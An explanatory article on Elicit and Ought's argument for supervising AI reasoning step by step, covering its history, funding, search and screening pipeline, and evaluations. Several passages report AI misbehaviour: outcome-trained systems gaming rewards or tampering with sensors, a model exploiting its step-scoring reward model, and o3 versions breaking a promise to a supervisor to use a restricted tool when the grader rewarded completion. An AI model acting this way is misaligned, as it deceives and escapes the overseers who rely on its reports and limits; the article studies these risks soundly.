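# Elicit, the AI research assistant built by Ought

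## What Elicit is and how it came about

Elicit is a web application that uses language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find and summarise scientific papers. A user types a research question in ordinary English, for example how creatine affects cognition. Elicit returns a table with a row for each paper and a column for each detail the user wants, such as the number of participants, the dose or the main finding. The user can add columns, upload other papers, or ask for a report with citations for its claims. As of October 2026, Elicit searches 138 million academic papers and 545,000 clinical trials. It also has a workflow for systematic reviews, which are literature reviews that follow a written plan to find, select and combine all the studies on a question. Its research agent can draw on other data and produce figures and slides.

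The company behind Elicit, which has the same name, grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI safety. Ought wanted to know whether people could trust an AI system with hard thinking if they checked each step of its reasoning instead of only its final results. It used Elicit to test this approach, called process supervision, on real work.

### Ought's beginnings

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, founded Ought after a PhD at MIT and a postdoc at Stanford. In a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he said he wanted to build tools that help people reason, but it was hard to hire good engineers in academia, and a startup seemed premature because nobody yet knew how to put reasoning into machines. As a nonprofit lab, Ought could do research until the technology arrived.

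Ought took in $118,275 and paid Stuhlmüller nothing in the year to February 2018, the first year covered by the tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. In May 2018 it received $525,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* says one reason for the grant was that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised the grantmaker, was excited by the plan. Christiano also gave Ought money himself and sat on its board, and five years later he was one of the three people who decided to spin Elicit off. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Ought*, the lab had received $5 million from the Future Fund (the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX), over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These grants and one smaller one total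 about $9 million.

Jungwon Byun joined Ought in 2019 from financial technology, with a background in marketing. A mutual friend introduced Byun and Stuhlmüller, and they vetted each other in a shared document of questions that grew to around 50 pages. Stuhlmüller counts Byun as a co-founder because both Elicit and Ought before it turned out very different from what he had started.

Language models could do little at the time, so Ought ran its experiments with people. One participant read a whole text, and another, who read only part of it, judged the first one's work. This simulated a future in which an AI system has read far more than the person supervising it. The experiments drew on factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard thinking task into small subtasks that each need little context. Ought finished the experiments at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020) and then built its first product.

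### A forecasting tool with the same name

That product was already called Elicit, but it was a forecasting tool and did not involve scientific papers. Ought offered it in 2020 to users of Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* describes it as "a tool for converting your beliefs into probabilities". A forecaster might enter a 20% chance that some number ends up below one value and a 70% chance that it ends up below a higher one. Elicit fitted a probability curve to those beliefs and submitted it to Metaculus.

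*Judgmental forecasting today* (Ought, 2020) reports that by October 2020 users could also attach notes to parts of a forecast, break a question into smaller ones, keep every earlier version and get alerts when prediction markets moved. They used the tool for questions such as how many people would die of Ebola before 2021 and what SpaceX would be worth in 2030.

Ought liked forecasting partly because it is hard to train a model to do. A model that imitates human forecasters probably won't become much better than they are, and one that learns by trial and error needs quick feedback, which a forecast about 2030 won't provide for years. If a chain of small, checkable steps could get around these problems, forecasting would be a good place to show it. In 2020, users still did nearly all the thinking, but Ought planned for language models to take over more of it by suggesting relevant factors,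 finding past data and eventually pulling facts out of long papers.

After a few months, the founders changed their minds about what forecasters lacked. Byun told Latent Space that the main obstacle was research rather than probabilities. People couldn't make interesting predictions because they hadn't done the research, which took too long. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was general enough to help with many kinds of research. Byun dates the decision to build a product to the start of 2021. That date fits the research assistant but not the forecasting tool, which was already in use in autumn 2020.

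### The literature review workflow of 2021

Nobody at Ought quite knew what a research assistant should do. The team built tools for finding experts in a field and for sharpening a research question. One early feature had GPT-3 brainstorm research questions and then split each into further questions, but Byun says it didn't work and was "kind of overwhelming". Literature review had been the first idea, before forecasting, but the founders had dropped it because they expected many others to build the same thing.

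Users led Ought back to literature review. The sign-up form asked people why they had come, and Byun remembers everyone saying they needed help with it. But *Elicit*, Ought's progress review of April 2022, puts the share at around 30% of the researchers who signed up, still by far the largest group.

Stuhlmüller wrote the first version over a weekend. It took a question and gave back a list of claims from papers, but both were often irrelevant. The team printed out bad results and hung them on the wall to shame itself into doing better. It also aimed to launch a feature every week and double the number of users every month.

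By April 2022, Ought had spent about seven months on the literature workflow. The workflow chained about ten small language-model tasks, such as ranking papers, summarising an abstract in one sentence and picking out the sample population. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University who had been trying Elicit since December 2021, recalls that the table of papers came first. Elicit did not write a direct answer above the table until September 2022.

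Choosing researchers as the first customers also suited Ought's safety interests. Researchers often care as much about how someone reached a conclusion as about the conclusion itself. Systematic reviewers in particular have written down their methods step by step, which gave Ought a process to copy and results to compare with its own.

### The spin-off and the investors

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

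Because Stuhlmüller and Byun were moving to the buyer, the seller's decision fell to a board of three made up of Christiano, the AI researcher Owain Evans and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. The board described itself as free of conflicts of interest in the new company. It took advice from nonprofit lawyers and had an independent valuation of the intellectual property. Tax filings on ProPublica show that Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023 and that Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August. Evans and Christiano had been on the board since the first filing, so they were independent of the new company but already familiar with the project.

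The board thought the sale was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because Elicit could raise money and grow as a company in a way that the nonprofit could not. It also considered the sale financially prudent for Ought, because Ought kept an equity stake in Elicit. The board did not disclose the size of the stake or the price the valuation supported, so outsiders can't judge whether Ought got a good deal. Ought went nearly dormant, and the board expected minimal operations for the next few years. It said that Ought might resume activities if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

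Elicit announced a $9 million seed round at the same time, about as much as all the grants to Ought on the 2022 list combined. Elicit reported that the venture fund Fifty Years led the round and that the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. Stuhlmüller recalls other venture capitalists objecting that researchers have no money and asking why the team didn't build a legal assistant instead.

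In February 2025, Elicit raised $22 million in a second round led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. The company said it would use the money to expand beyond academic research and support decisions in organisations of all kinds. This aim is closer to Ought's in 2020, when it wanted to improve reasoning in general and saw forecasting as one case of it.

### How many people use Elicit

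All the public user figures come from Ought or Elicit, and they do not all measure the same thing. In April 2022 Ought counted a little over 1,500 monthly users. About 150 of them used the tool on more than five days that month, and at least 8% had ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community, the circles that provided much of Ought's funding. By September 2023 Elicit had over 200,000 monthly users, a more than 130-fold increase in 17 months. The number of users had doubled about every two and a half months, more slowly than the monthly doubling Byun had aimed for. Elicit was still free for most of that time.

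In February 2025, another 17 months later, Elicit's monthly audience was more than 400,000. It had only doubled in that time, after growing 130-fold in the previous 17 months.

After that, the company's headline number changed. By May 2025, Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* included the sentence "Over 2 million researchers have used Elicit", which is a running total of everyone who ever tried it. The October 2026 home page has "trusted by over 5 million researchers", which is not a monthly count either, so comparing it with the 400,000 of early 2025 gives a meaningless growth rate. A running total can't fall, even if most of the people in it tried the tool once and left.

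### Systematic reviews, and how to score a search

Much of what Elicit does imitates a systematic review, and most tests of its accuracy use systematic reviews as the standard. A review team usually works in this order:

1. It writes a plan, the protocol, which sets out the question and the methods, and often registers it publicly.
2. It searches several databases and removes the duplicates.
3. It screens the titles and abstracts, that is, it decides which papers meet the review's inclusion criteria.
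4. It obtains the full text of the papers that remain and screens them again.
5. It groups together reports of the same study and extracts the data, copying defined facts such as sample size or outcome from each paper into a table.
6. It combines the results and writes the review.

Elicit describes reviews that start with up to 20,000 papers and end with 30 to 100, from which teams of three to five people extract the data. Two people often extract the same facts independently while a third checks them.

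All this takes longer than the teams expect. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (Bugajska, Hild and colleagues, 2025) followed reviews of animal studies from their registered protocols. The teams had planned for a median of 6.8 months, but they needed 11.5 months to submit the review to a journal and 16.2 months to publish it. Only about half of the registered reviews were published. Reviews of human studies take around 17 months. At Cochrane, a large organisation that produces health care reviews mostly with volunteers, the median time from protocol to publication was 2.4 years, according to *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing*. The delay matters outside universities because medical guidelines rely on these reviews, and doctors may keep following an outdated guideline until the new review is ready.

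One cause of the delay is that most of what a search finds is useless. Two measures describe how good a search is:

Recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers

Precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found

Medical researchers often say sensitivity instead of recall. Recall and precision can be far apart. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) examines a Cochrane review of breast reconstruction after mastectomy. The reviewers had screened 6,308 records and included 41 publications. Lau and Golder later found four more that belonged in the review, for a total of 45. The original search therefore had a recall of 41 ÷ 45, or 91%, and a precision of 41 ÷ 6,308, or 0.65%, which means the reviewers had to look at about 154 records for every one they kept.

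This is fairly normal. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* (2025) found a median precision of 0.83% for the original searches in its sample of reviews, or one useful paper in about 120. Broadening a search tends to raise recall but lower precision, because it finds more relevant studies and more irrelevant ones. Reviewers favour recall because an irrelevant abstract only takes some time to read, whereas a missing trial could change the review's conclusion. Recall is also harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers on a question. The 45 in the example are only those found so far.

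## Ought's case for supervising each step of reasoning

Ought's plan for trustworthy AI depended on factored cognition, the idea that hard questions can be split into pieces that people can judge separately. If they can't, every step may look fine while the conclusion is wrong. One of Ought's experiments with human participants tested this idea.

### The film review experiment

In the experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, an employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then built an argument for it even if it was false. In the longest version ("depth 2"), a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second person who had read the review added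 quotations that counted against the argument.

Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. Judges who saw only a claim and no argument did no better than chance. At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and rejected 38, of which 14 were true:

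Precision = 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91

Recall = 10 ÷ 24 = 0.42

Accuracy = (10 + 24) ÷ 49 = 0.69

Precision here is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims. For comparison, rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

These numbers overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. The best setting passed a step if roughly its most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance. With a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to be above 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. Few settings did well, because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

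Longer arguments make this worse. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in ten, and their errors are independent. They would then accept a true claim with a four-step argument 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one with a twenty-step argument 12% of the time. To accept the twenty-step argument 90% of the time, they would have to accept about 99.5% of sound steps. The depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and a recall of 0.42 is about what one would expect if judges accepted 81% of sound steps. A more lenient pass mark would raise recall but also let more false claims through.

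Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults (one of them is a college graduate), but the evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. More judges would not have helped much, since they would all have lacked the same context.

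Ought hoped that deeper arguments would let judges handle harder questions, but the experiment provides little evidence for this. Accuracy was 0.65 for arguments with only one layer of quotations, and Ought could not tell whether the difference from 0.69 was real. Some depth-2 judges had also seen slightly more text. In a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought's next serious test of factored cognition was Elicit, which used language models instead of the participants.

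### Process against outcomes

In 2022 Ought set out the wider argument for building AI this way. Under outcome supervision, developers score a system's final results and adjust all its parts together to raise the score. The parts may then do nothing that a person could recognise or check. Under process supervision, people work out which steps a task needs and check that each one does its job. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space.

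Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Developers building an AI business adviser could train it on past returns, so that it picks actions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to propose actions that look good in advance to a person who has examined them carefully. A mixed version would propose actions the second way and use predicted returns to choose among them.

Ought gave two main reasons to supervise process rather than outcomes. One is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and much of AI policy, have no outcome to train on. Persuasion is easier to train, because a developer can quickly see whether a short conversation changed someone's mind. So if developers rely on outcomes, AI will probably get good at persuading people and holding their attention before it gets good at careful reasoning. Ought built a research tool largely because it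 wanted to reverse that order.

The other reason is that a system can game an outcome measure. Developers can't write down everything they want in the long run, so they train on a stand-in, such as whether people rate the results highly. The stand-in doesn't fully separate good results from those that only seem good. A capable enough system might find it easier to get high ratings by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what people want. Supervising each step avoids this problem because the system isn't trained on such a score.

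When people do the checking, I think the second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a single step can also look better than it is.

In the film review experiment, judges accepted an argument that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread. The judges missed this gap even though they had only one step to check. Smaller steps make such mistakes less likely but don't rule them out.

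Ought expected Elicit to help with AI alignment in two ways. First, Elicit would be a working example of a capable system built from steps people understand, and others could learn from it how to build more powerful AI safely. This matters little unless such systems can compete with ones trained end to end. Second, Elicit would increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, including reasoning about AI policy and alignment. This depends only on whether Elicit helps people think, not on how it works inside, so it could succeed even if the first failed.

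### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives Ought's most detailed evidence on the first point. It starts from the method Elicit used at the time to answer questions about a paper, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone.

Ought improved this method through repeated testing. A developer ran the program on papers with known answers, looked for the step that caused each failure, fixed it, often by splitting it into smaller steps, and ran the program again. To find the faulty steps, the team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool that records the prompt and reply for each call to a language model. ICE shows the calls as a tree, so a developer can trace a wrong answer back to its source even in a run with thousands of calls.

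The team tested the final programs on questions it had kept aside:

| Task | Test size | Elicit's method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
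| Questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on whether a trial used a placebo, though it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time. The rise from 25% to 65% on placebo descriptions means 13 correct answers out of 20 instead of 5. The papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the 135 trial groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, more than Elicit's method did.

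The QASPER result is more convincing because the winning method, which Reppert and colleagues had developed on the adherence task, also performed best on questions from a different field. For each paragraph, the program measured how likely the language model was to reply that the answer was not mentioned, and kept the paragraphs where that reply was unlikely. It then showed the model a few worked examples before asking for an answer.

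ICE also revealed an unexpected result in the placebo task. The developers had written two methods for reaching an answer, both modelled on how they read such papers themselves. The first listed the groups in the trial, described each and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. The second asked about a placebo in every paragraph and combined the replies. Almost all the improvement came from the second method. Whenever the first tentatively found a placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it answered "unclear". The traces made this easy to see, which supports Ought's claim that visible steps help developers.

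The supervisors in all these tests were developers who already had the right answers. They used those answers to find out which programs failed and which changes helped, so outcomes still guided the work, even though nobody trained the whole program on them. Ought's safety argument is about a harder case, in which a supervisor has to judge the steps without knowing the answer. The 2020 judges were in that position and did much worse.

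### The competition from outcome training

Reppert and colleagues at Ought expected outcome training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless someone built better tools for process supervision. Computer vision and language processing had both started with structured systems made of separate parts, and end-to-end training had outperformed those systems. Anyone with a working chain of steps can also improve its score by training all the steps together, but the individual steps may then lose their meaning.

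Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself, with one part rejecting any change that made another part harder to understand. A reader objected that the people running such a system would have little reason to add this rule, since they would face strong pressure to optimise for results. The reader thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost, because a company can reuse the same vision component in many robots.

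The fear about performance looks justified for problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, but not good reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this.

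DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning so that developers can train on the scores. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the model that scored it. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that one such scoring model became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, and that using it to guide a search worked no better than generating several complete answers and picking the best.

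This counts against rewarding correct steps during training, which Ought did not do with Elicit. Ought wrote a program that calls a language model many times, and developers inspected the calls and repaired the program. They did not turn their judgments into a reward, so the language model had no step-by-step score to exploit. Defining the steps is also easier in a literature review, where researchers have already written down the method, than in an open-ended mathematics problem. Ought's approach also has an advantage over having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, because that text may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. If a separate call gets only the earlier reasoning and has to answer from it, the reasoning must have contributed.

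The two kinds of training are also less separate than the 2022 argument implies. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) combines them in one reward, with an adjustable weight on correct steps relative to the final answer, to discourage models from reaching right answers by invalid reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes alone can make a model better at checking steps, but that this depends on the model. One model kept improving at both judging final answers and finding faulty steps, while another got better at judging answers but later got worse at finding faulty steps.

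DeepSeek's success also does not refute Ought's first reason. DeepSeek's method needs a reliable way to check answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that scaling the method up for tasks without one, such as writing, is an open challenge. A literature review is closer to writing than to competition mathematics, because no program can check whether its conclusion is right.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for Ought's second reason. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership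 wanted the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete a task.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. This shows that training on outcomes can produce what Ought warned of in 2022, a model whose honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward. The figures don't show how the released o3 behaves, because these versions had no safety training and the study covers mainly coding tasks.

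Elicit can't escape this problem entirely, since each of its steps runs on a trained language model. Ought accepted that neural networks always involve some optimisation for outcomes. It hoped that a model with a small task and little memory would have less opportunity to optimise for anything else.

### The risk of speeding up AI

A research tool also helps AI researchers, and some of their work makes AI more powerful without making it safer. When a reader on the EA Forum raised concerns about how others might use Elicit, Ought conceded that the tool would contribute something to AI capabilities. It still expected Elicit to reduce the overall risk, because Elicit would lead to more and better thinking about how to avoid catastrophe and would move AI development towards a method that is easier to make safe. Ought added that if Elicit is useful enough to speed up capabilities much, it should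 be just as useful for safety.

Even so, a tool that is equally useful to everyone gives the most help to the field with the most researchers. Ought saw this and said it would shift the balance by focusing on safety research, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". It also pointed out that, as a nonprofit, it didn't have to make a commercially successful product, but that was no longer much of a safeguard once Elicit became a company with investors. The reader also remained uneasy because important actors rarely care enough about such risks, even ones that people can predict and plan for fairly well, like pandemics.

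## How Elicit goes from a question to a table of evidence

In an early 2022 essay, Byun and Stuhlmüller demonstrated Elicit with the question "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Athletes take creatine supplements for strength, and some researchers have tested whether creatine also helps people think. The question suits Elicit because these studies have a common form, in which researchers compare the test results of people who take creatine with those of people who don't. The models and the scale have changed since 2022, but Elicit's steps from question to table still follow roughly the same order.

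### The pipeline of 2022

Elicit searched Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, and used language models to rank the results by how likely they were to answer the question. Most of the remaining tasks used abstracts. One summarised in a single sentence how each abstract would answer the question, and another classified the answers to yes/no questions as yes or no. A separate model identified randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. Other tasks extracted the population, location, intervention and outcome. Ought also built a subtask that searched later papers for criticism of a study's methods.

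Some tasks had to wait for others. Elicit couldn't summarise the top papers, for example, before it had ranked them. Ought's engineers only had to state which task depended on which. A program then worked out the schedule, ran as many tasks as possible at the same time and sent results to the user's screen as they came in. Running tasks at the same time mattered because the largest models took more than a second per request. If ten papers each need five one-second requests, the requests take 50 seconds one after another but about one second all at once.

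A user who found a good paper on creatine could select it and ask for more like it. Elicit then searched the paper's references and all the later papers that cited it. Researchers already did this by hand, but the number of papers soon became too large to manage. Byun and Stuhlmüller contrasted Elicit's whole process with asking GPT-3 directly, which gave a coherent answer but no sources to check it against.

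### Fine-tuning the one-sentence answer

The model misreported sources even when it had them. In late 2021 Ought used the one-sentence answer as a case study in making a single subtask reliable. At first it prompted GPT-3 with a few worked examples, the question and the abstract. The answers were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some had no basis in the abstract, a failure called confabulation or, more often, hallucination. Ought described the problem as "capable but unaligned" because GPT-3 had the whole abstract and could have copied the most relevant sentence.

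Ought then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples of the task. The first fine-tuned model gave more relevant and readable answers but made things up more often. For a research tool this was arguably a step backwards, because readers are less likely to doubt a clear and relevant answer. Ought fine-tuned more models on progressively better data, and these made things up less often without giving less relevant answers. This suggests that the early examples had taught the model what a good answer looks like but not to use only information from the abstract.

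Even then, about 10% of the answers misrepresented their source, which Ought considered unacceptable. Ought planned to add models to check whether the abstract supported each answer.

### Searching by meaning

Elicit launched a workflow for full systematic reviews on 20 February 2025, and Lau and Golder asked it their first question four days later. The workflow started with a research question and returned the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant.

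This kind of search usually relies on embeddings. A model turns the question and each paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search engine compares the question's list with each paper's, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the closest papers. A trial of creatine and "working memory" can therefore rank high for a question about cognition even if it never uses that word. Elicit's *From grep to SPLADE* describes two weaknesses of the method: the same query can give different results on different runs if developers aren't careful, and users can't see why one paper ranks above another.

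The main risk at this stage is that a relevant paper ranks too low to be among the 500. Users could edit the screening criteria afterwards, but this did not change which papers were in that set. In the four reviews that Lau and Golder repeated, Elicit missed 125 papers that the original reviewers had included, and 91 of those were not among the 500. At least 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, which Lau and Golder name as Elicit's database, so ranking was probably a bigger problem than coverage. Lau and Golder also relied on the search more than the company intended, since Elicit wrote in March 2025 that it expected reviewers to bring papers they had found elsewhere and use its search to add to them.

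Elicit added keyword search in October 2025, so a reviewer can now search for "creatine AND (cognition OR memory)" and report the exact query. In 2026 Elicit conceded that search by meaning is "less transparent and reproducible" and recommended starting with keywords, then searching by meaning to find papers the keywords missed. The first search now returns up to 1,000 papers, and customers on the largest plan can gather 40,000 for one review.

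### Screening

Elicit drafts the screening criteria from the research question, and the user can change them. For creatine, they might require human participants, a creatine supplement, a comparison group and a measure of cognition. In the version that Lau and Golder tested, a model judged each paper against each criterion. Elicit then combined the judgments into a score that gave more weight to the more important criteria. In outline:

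Score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here *a* is how well the paper meets a criterion and *w* is that criterion's weight. Elicit set the cut-off automatically, but users could overrule any decision. The result was a spreadsheet with a row for each paper and a column for each criterion.

With a score like this, a paper can fail one criterion and make up for it on the others. Suppose a paper gets one point for each of the four creatine criteria it meets, and the cut-off is 2.5. A study of creatine in mice could then score 3 and be included. This may be why Elicit accepted nine papers from before 2015 in one of Lau and Golder's tests, although a criterion explicitly excluded them. The cut-off also wrongly excluded a paper that met every criterion, because it scored 4.8 and Elicit required more than 4.8.

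Other relevant papers failed screening because the model could not determine a detail, such as the publication date or whether the study took place in the UK. The criteria can also be wrong. When Elicit tested its own screening in March 2025, it traced half of the wrong exclusions to criteria it had generated badly.

Elicit's *Introducing Strict Screening and 80-Paper Reports* (2025) introduced a change to the scoring that let users mark a criterion as strict. Elicit excluded papers that failed a strict criterion but kept those with an unclear result. According to Elicit's current help page, failing any criterion now excludes a paper. Traditional reviews work the same way, and this rule would exclude the mouse study, but one wrong judgment can also exclude a relevant paper. If a model wrongly fails a relevant paper on each of five criteria 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, about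 90% of relevant papers get through (0.98⁵).

Users can catch some of these errors because Elicit lists the excluded papers with the criterion each one failed. They can also overrule a decision, move the threshold, or add a second round of screening on the full texts. On its help page, Elicit also promises a supporting quote for every decision, but according to its developer documentation, the "fast" setting gives no quotes and wrongly excludes more papers than the "thorough" one.

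On the most expensive plan, two people can screen the same papers without seeing each other's decisions. But both see Elicit's recommendation, so they may make the same mistake if they trust it too much.

### Extracting the data

Elicit extracts data from the papers that pass screening into the columns of a table. For creatine, the columns could be dose, trial length, number of participants and memory test. Elicit suggests columns, and the user tries them on a few papers before running them on the rest. A model fills in each cell, and clicking on a cell brings up the supporting passages from the paper, so a reviewer can check a dose without searching the whole text.

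The quotes are less helpful when the text given to the model lacks the information. Elicit may have only a paper's abstract unless someone adds the full text. It also doesn't read figures by default, so it can miss a result that appears only in a graph. Reading figures counts as extra usage and requires one of the two highest plans.

The steps on Elicit's help page also don't include grouping reports of the same study, which review teams normally do before extracting data. If researchers published one creatine trial in two papers, it could take up two rows in the table, and a careless reader would count the same participants twice.

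### Writing the report

In the last step, a model turns the table into a report with citations for individual sentences. The report can include a flow diagram showing how many papers Elicit excluded and why. PRISMA, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, requires such a diagram.

By default, the report covers only the 80 papers with the highest screening scores. If 120 creatine studies pass screening, the report leaves out 40 of them, though they stay in the table. The score measures how well a paper fits the criteria, so a rigorous trial could be left out in favor of a weaker one that matches the question better. Paid plans offer higher limits of 135 or 200 papers.

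A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence. Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* found good support for only 62% of the claims made by the model Elicit chose for writing reports.

Elicit has offered shorter reports since February 2025 for people who don't need a full review. It describes them as rapid reviews that run automatically on the same engine and let users inspect and edit every intermediate step. Through the developer interface, a report takes 5 to 15 minutes and by default retrieves 50 papers and extracts data from 10.

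### The models underneath

Lau and Golder write that Elicit uses GPT-3, which was true in 2022 but is out of date. In late November 2025, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Elicit told customers that its Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans now used it. The company had compared the model with others separately on extraction and report writing. Because these steps are separate, developers can see which of them a new model improves.

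These quick changes also make Elicit harder to evaluate. Test results from one month may not apply to the next month's version, and a reviewer who repeats a review a year later may get different judgments from a different model.

### The Research Agent

Academic papers alone can't answer some questions about creatine. A company that wants to sell it as a memory aid would also need to know what regulators allow on the label and what competitors claim. Elicit released a test version of its Research Agent for this kind of work in December 2025 and a broader version in August 2026.

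The agent may first ask about the scope of a question, the sources to use and the form of the answer. It then makes a plan and carries it out, using up to ten sub-agents at once for parts that don't depend on each other. It can search papers, clinical trials, the web, regulatory filings, press releases, product labels and the user's own files. The user can then ask for changes or further analysis.

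Users also choose one of five effort levels. Elicit says the middle and highest levels usually lead to the same main conclusion, but the highest is better at finding contradictory studies and weaknesses in the evidence. For example, it may detect that several papers report on the same participants. The fixed workflow has no separate step for this.

### Access for other software, and Routines

Other programs can send requests to Elicit through its API (application programming interface) instead of the website. A drug company could use the API to run the same review for hundreds of diseases. Elicit also has a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The server lets people using Claude or ChatGPT search Elicit or start a review from the chatbot.

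Some tasks in the API still depend on others. A program can skip screening, but it can't request a report without extraction or screen full texts without screening abstracts first. In its documentation, Elicit tells AI agents to ask the person they are working for whether to use fast or thorough screening, rather than choose themselves. The API doesn't enforce this, so an agent can still send either setting without asking.

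Since September 2026, the Research Agent has also been able to work on a schedule. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (2026) explains that users describe a daily or weekly task in their own words, such as updating a summary every Monday with new evidence. The agent proposes instructions and a schedule, which the user can edit before switching the Routine on. Users can inspect the sources afterwards, but they don't have to. If the agent misreads a creatine trial one week and nobody notices, the mistake may remain in the summary when the agent updates it the next week.

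### How much of the fixed sequence is left

The systematic review workflow keeps most of this sequence, and Elicit recommends that workflow or its reports for questions that academic papers can answer. The Research Agent is a bigger departure, though Ought was planning something similar in 2022. It wanted Elicit to take a question such as how caffeine affects longevity and write a review process: find the 1,000 most relevant papers, keep those published after 2015, look for randomised trials and drop the small ones. The researcher would be able to change this process and inspect each step.

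With the agent, users can follow the work as it happens, read a description of its methods and trace claims to their sources. But its plan changes with the question, so they have less to compare its work with. Omissions are also harder to see. A systematic review lists every rejected paper and the reason, but according to Elicit's documentation, the source list for an agent session contains only the sources the agent cited. A user who suspects that the agent overlooked the negative creatine trials can ask it, but can't check a list of exclusions.

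Elicit argues that its approach still amounts to factored cognition, because it tests search, screening, extraction and reporting separately and agents can then combine them as a task requires. But even if each step works well, the combination may not. In one of the company's own examples, a doctoral student's coding agent uses Elicit to find papers for claims he has already written, then adds the citations to his draft. Even if every search works perfectly, he could end up with a well-cited argument that ignores the evidence against it. A systematic review is supposed to prevent this by fixing the question and the criteria before anyone knows the answer.

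Users can put some of the structure back with Skills, research procedures that a team writes once and then reuses. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) presents them as a way to spread an expert's methods to colleagues. A team could use a Skill to tell the agent to look for negative results every time, but someone has to think to include that instruction.

### Elicit and its rivals

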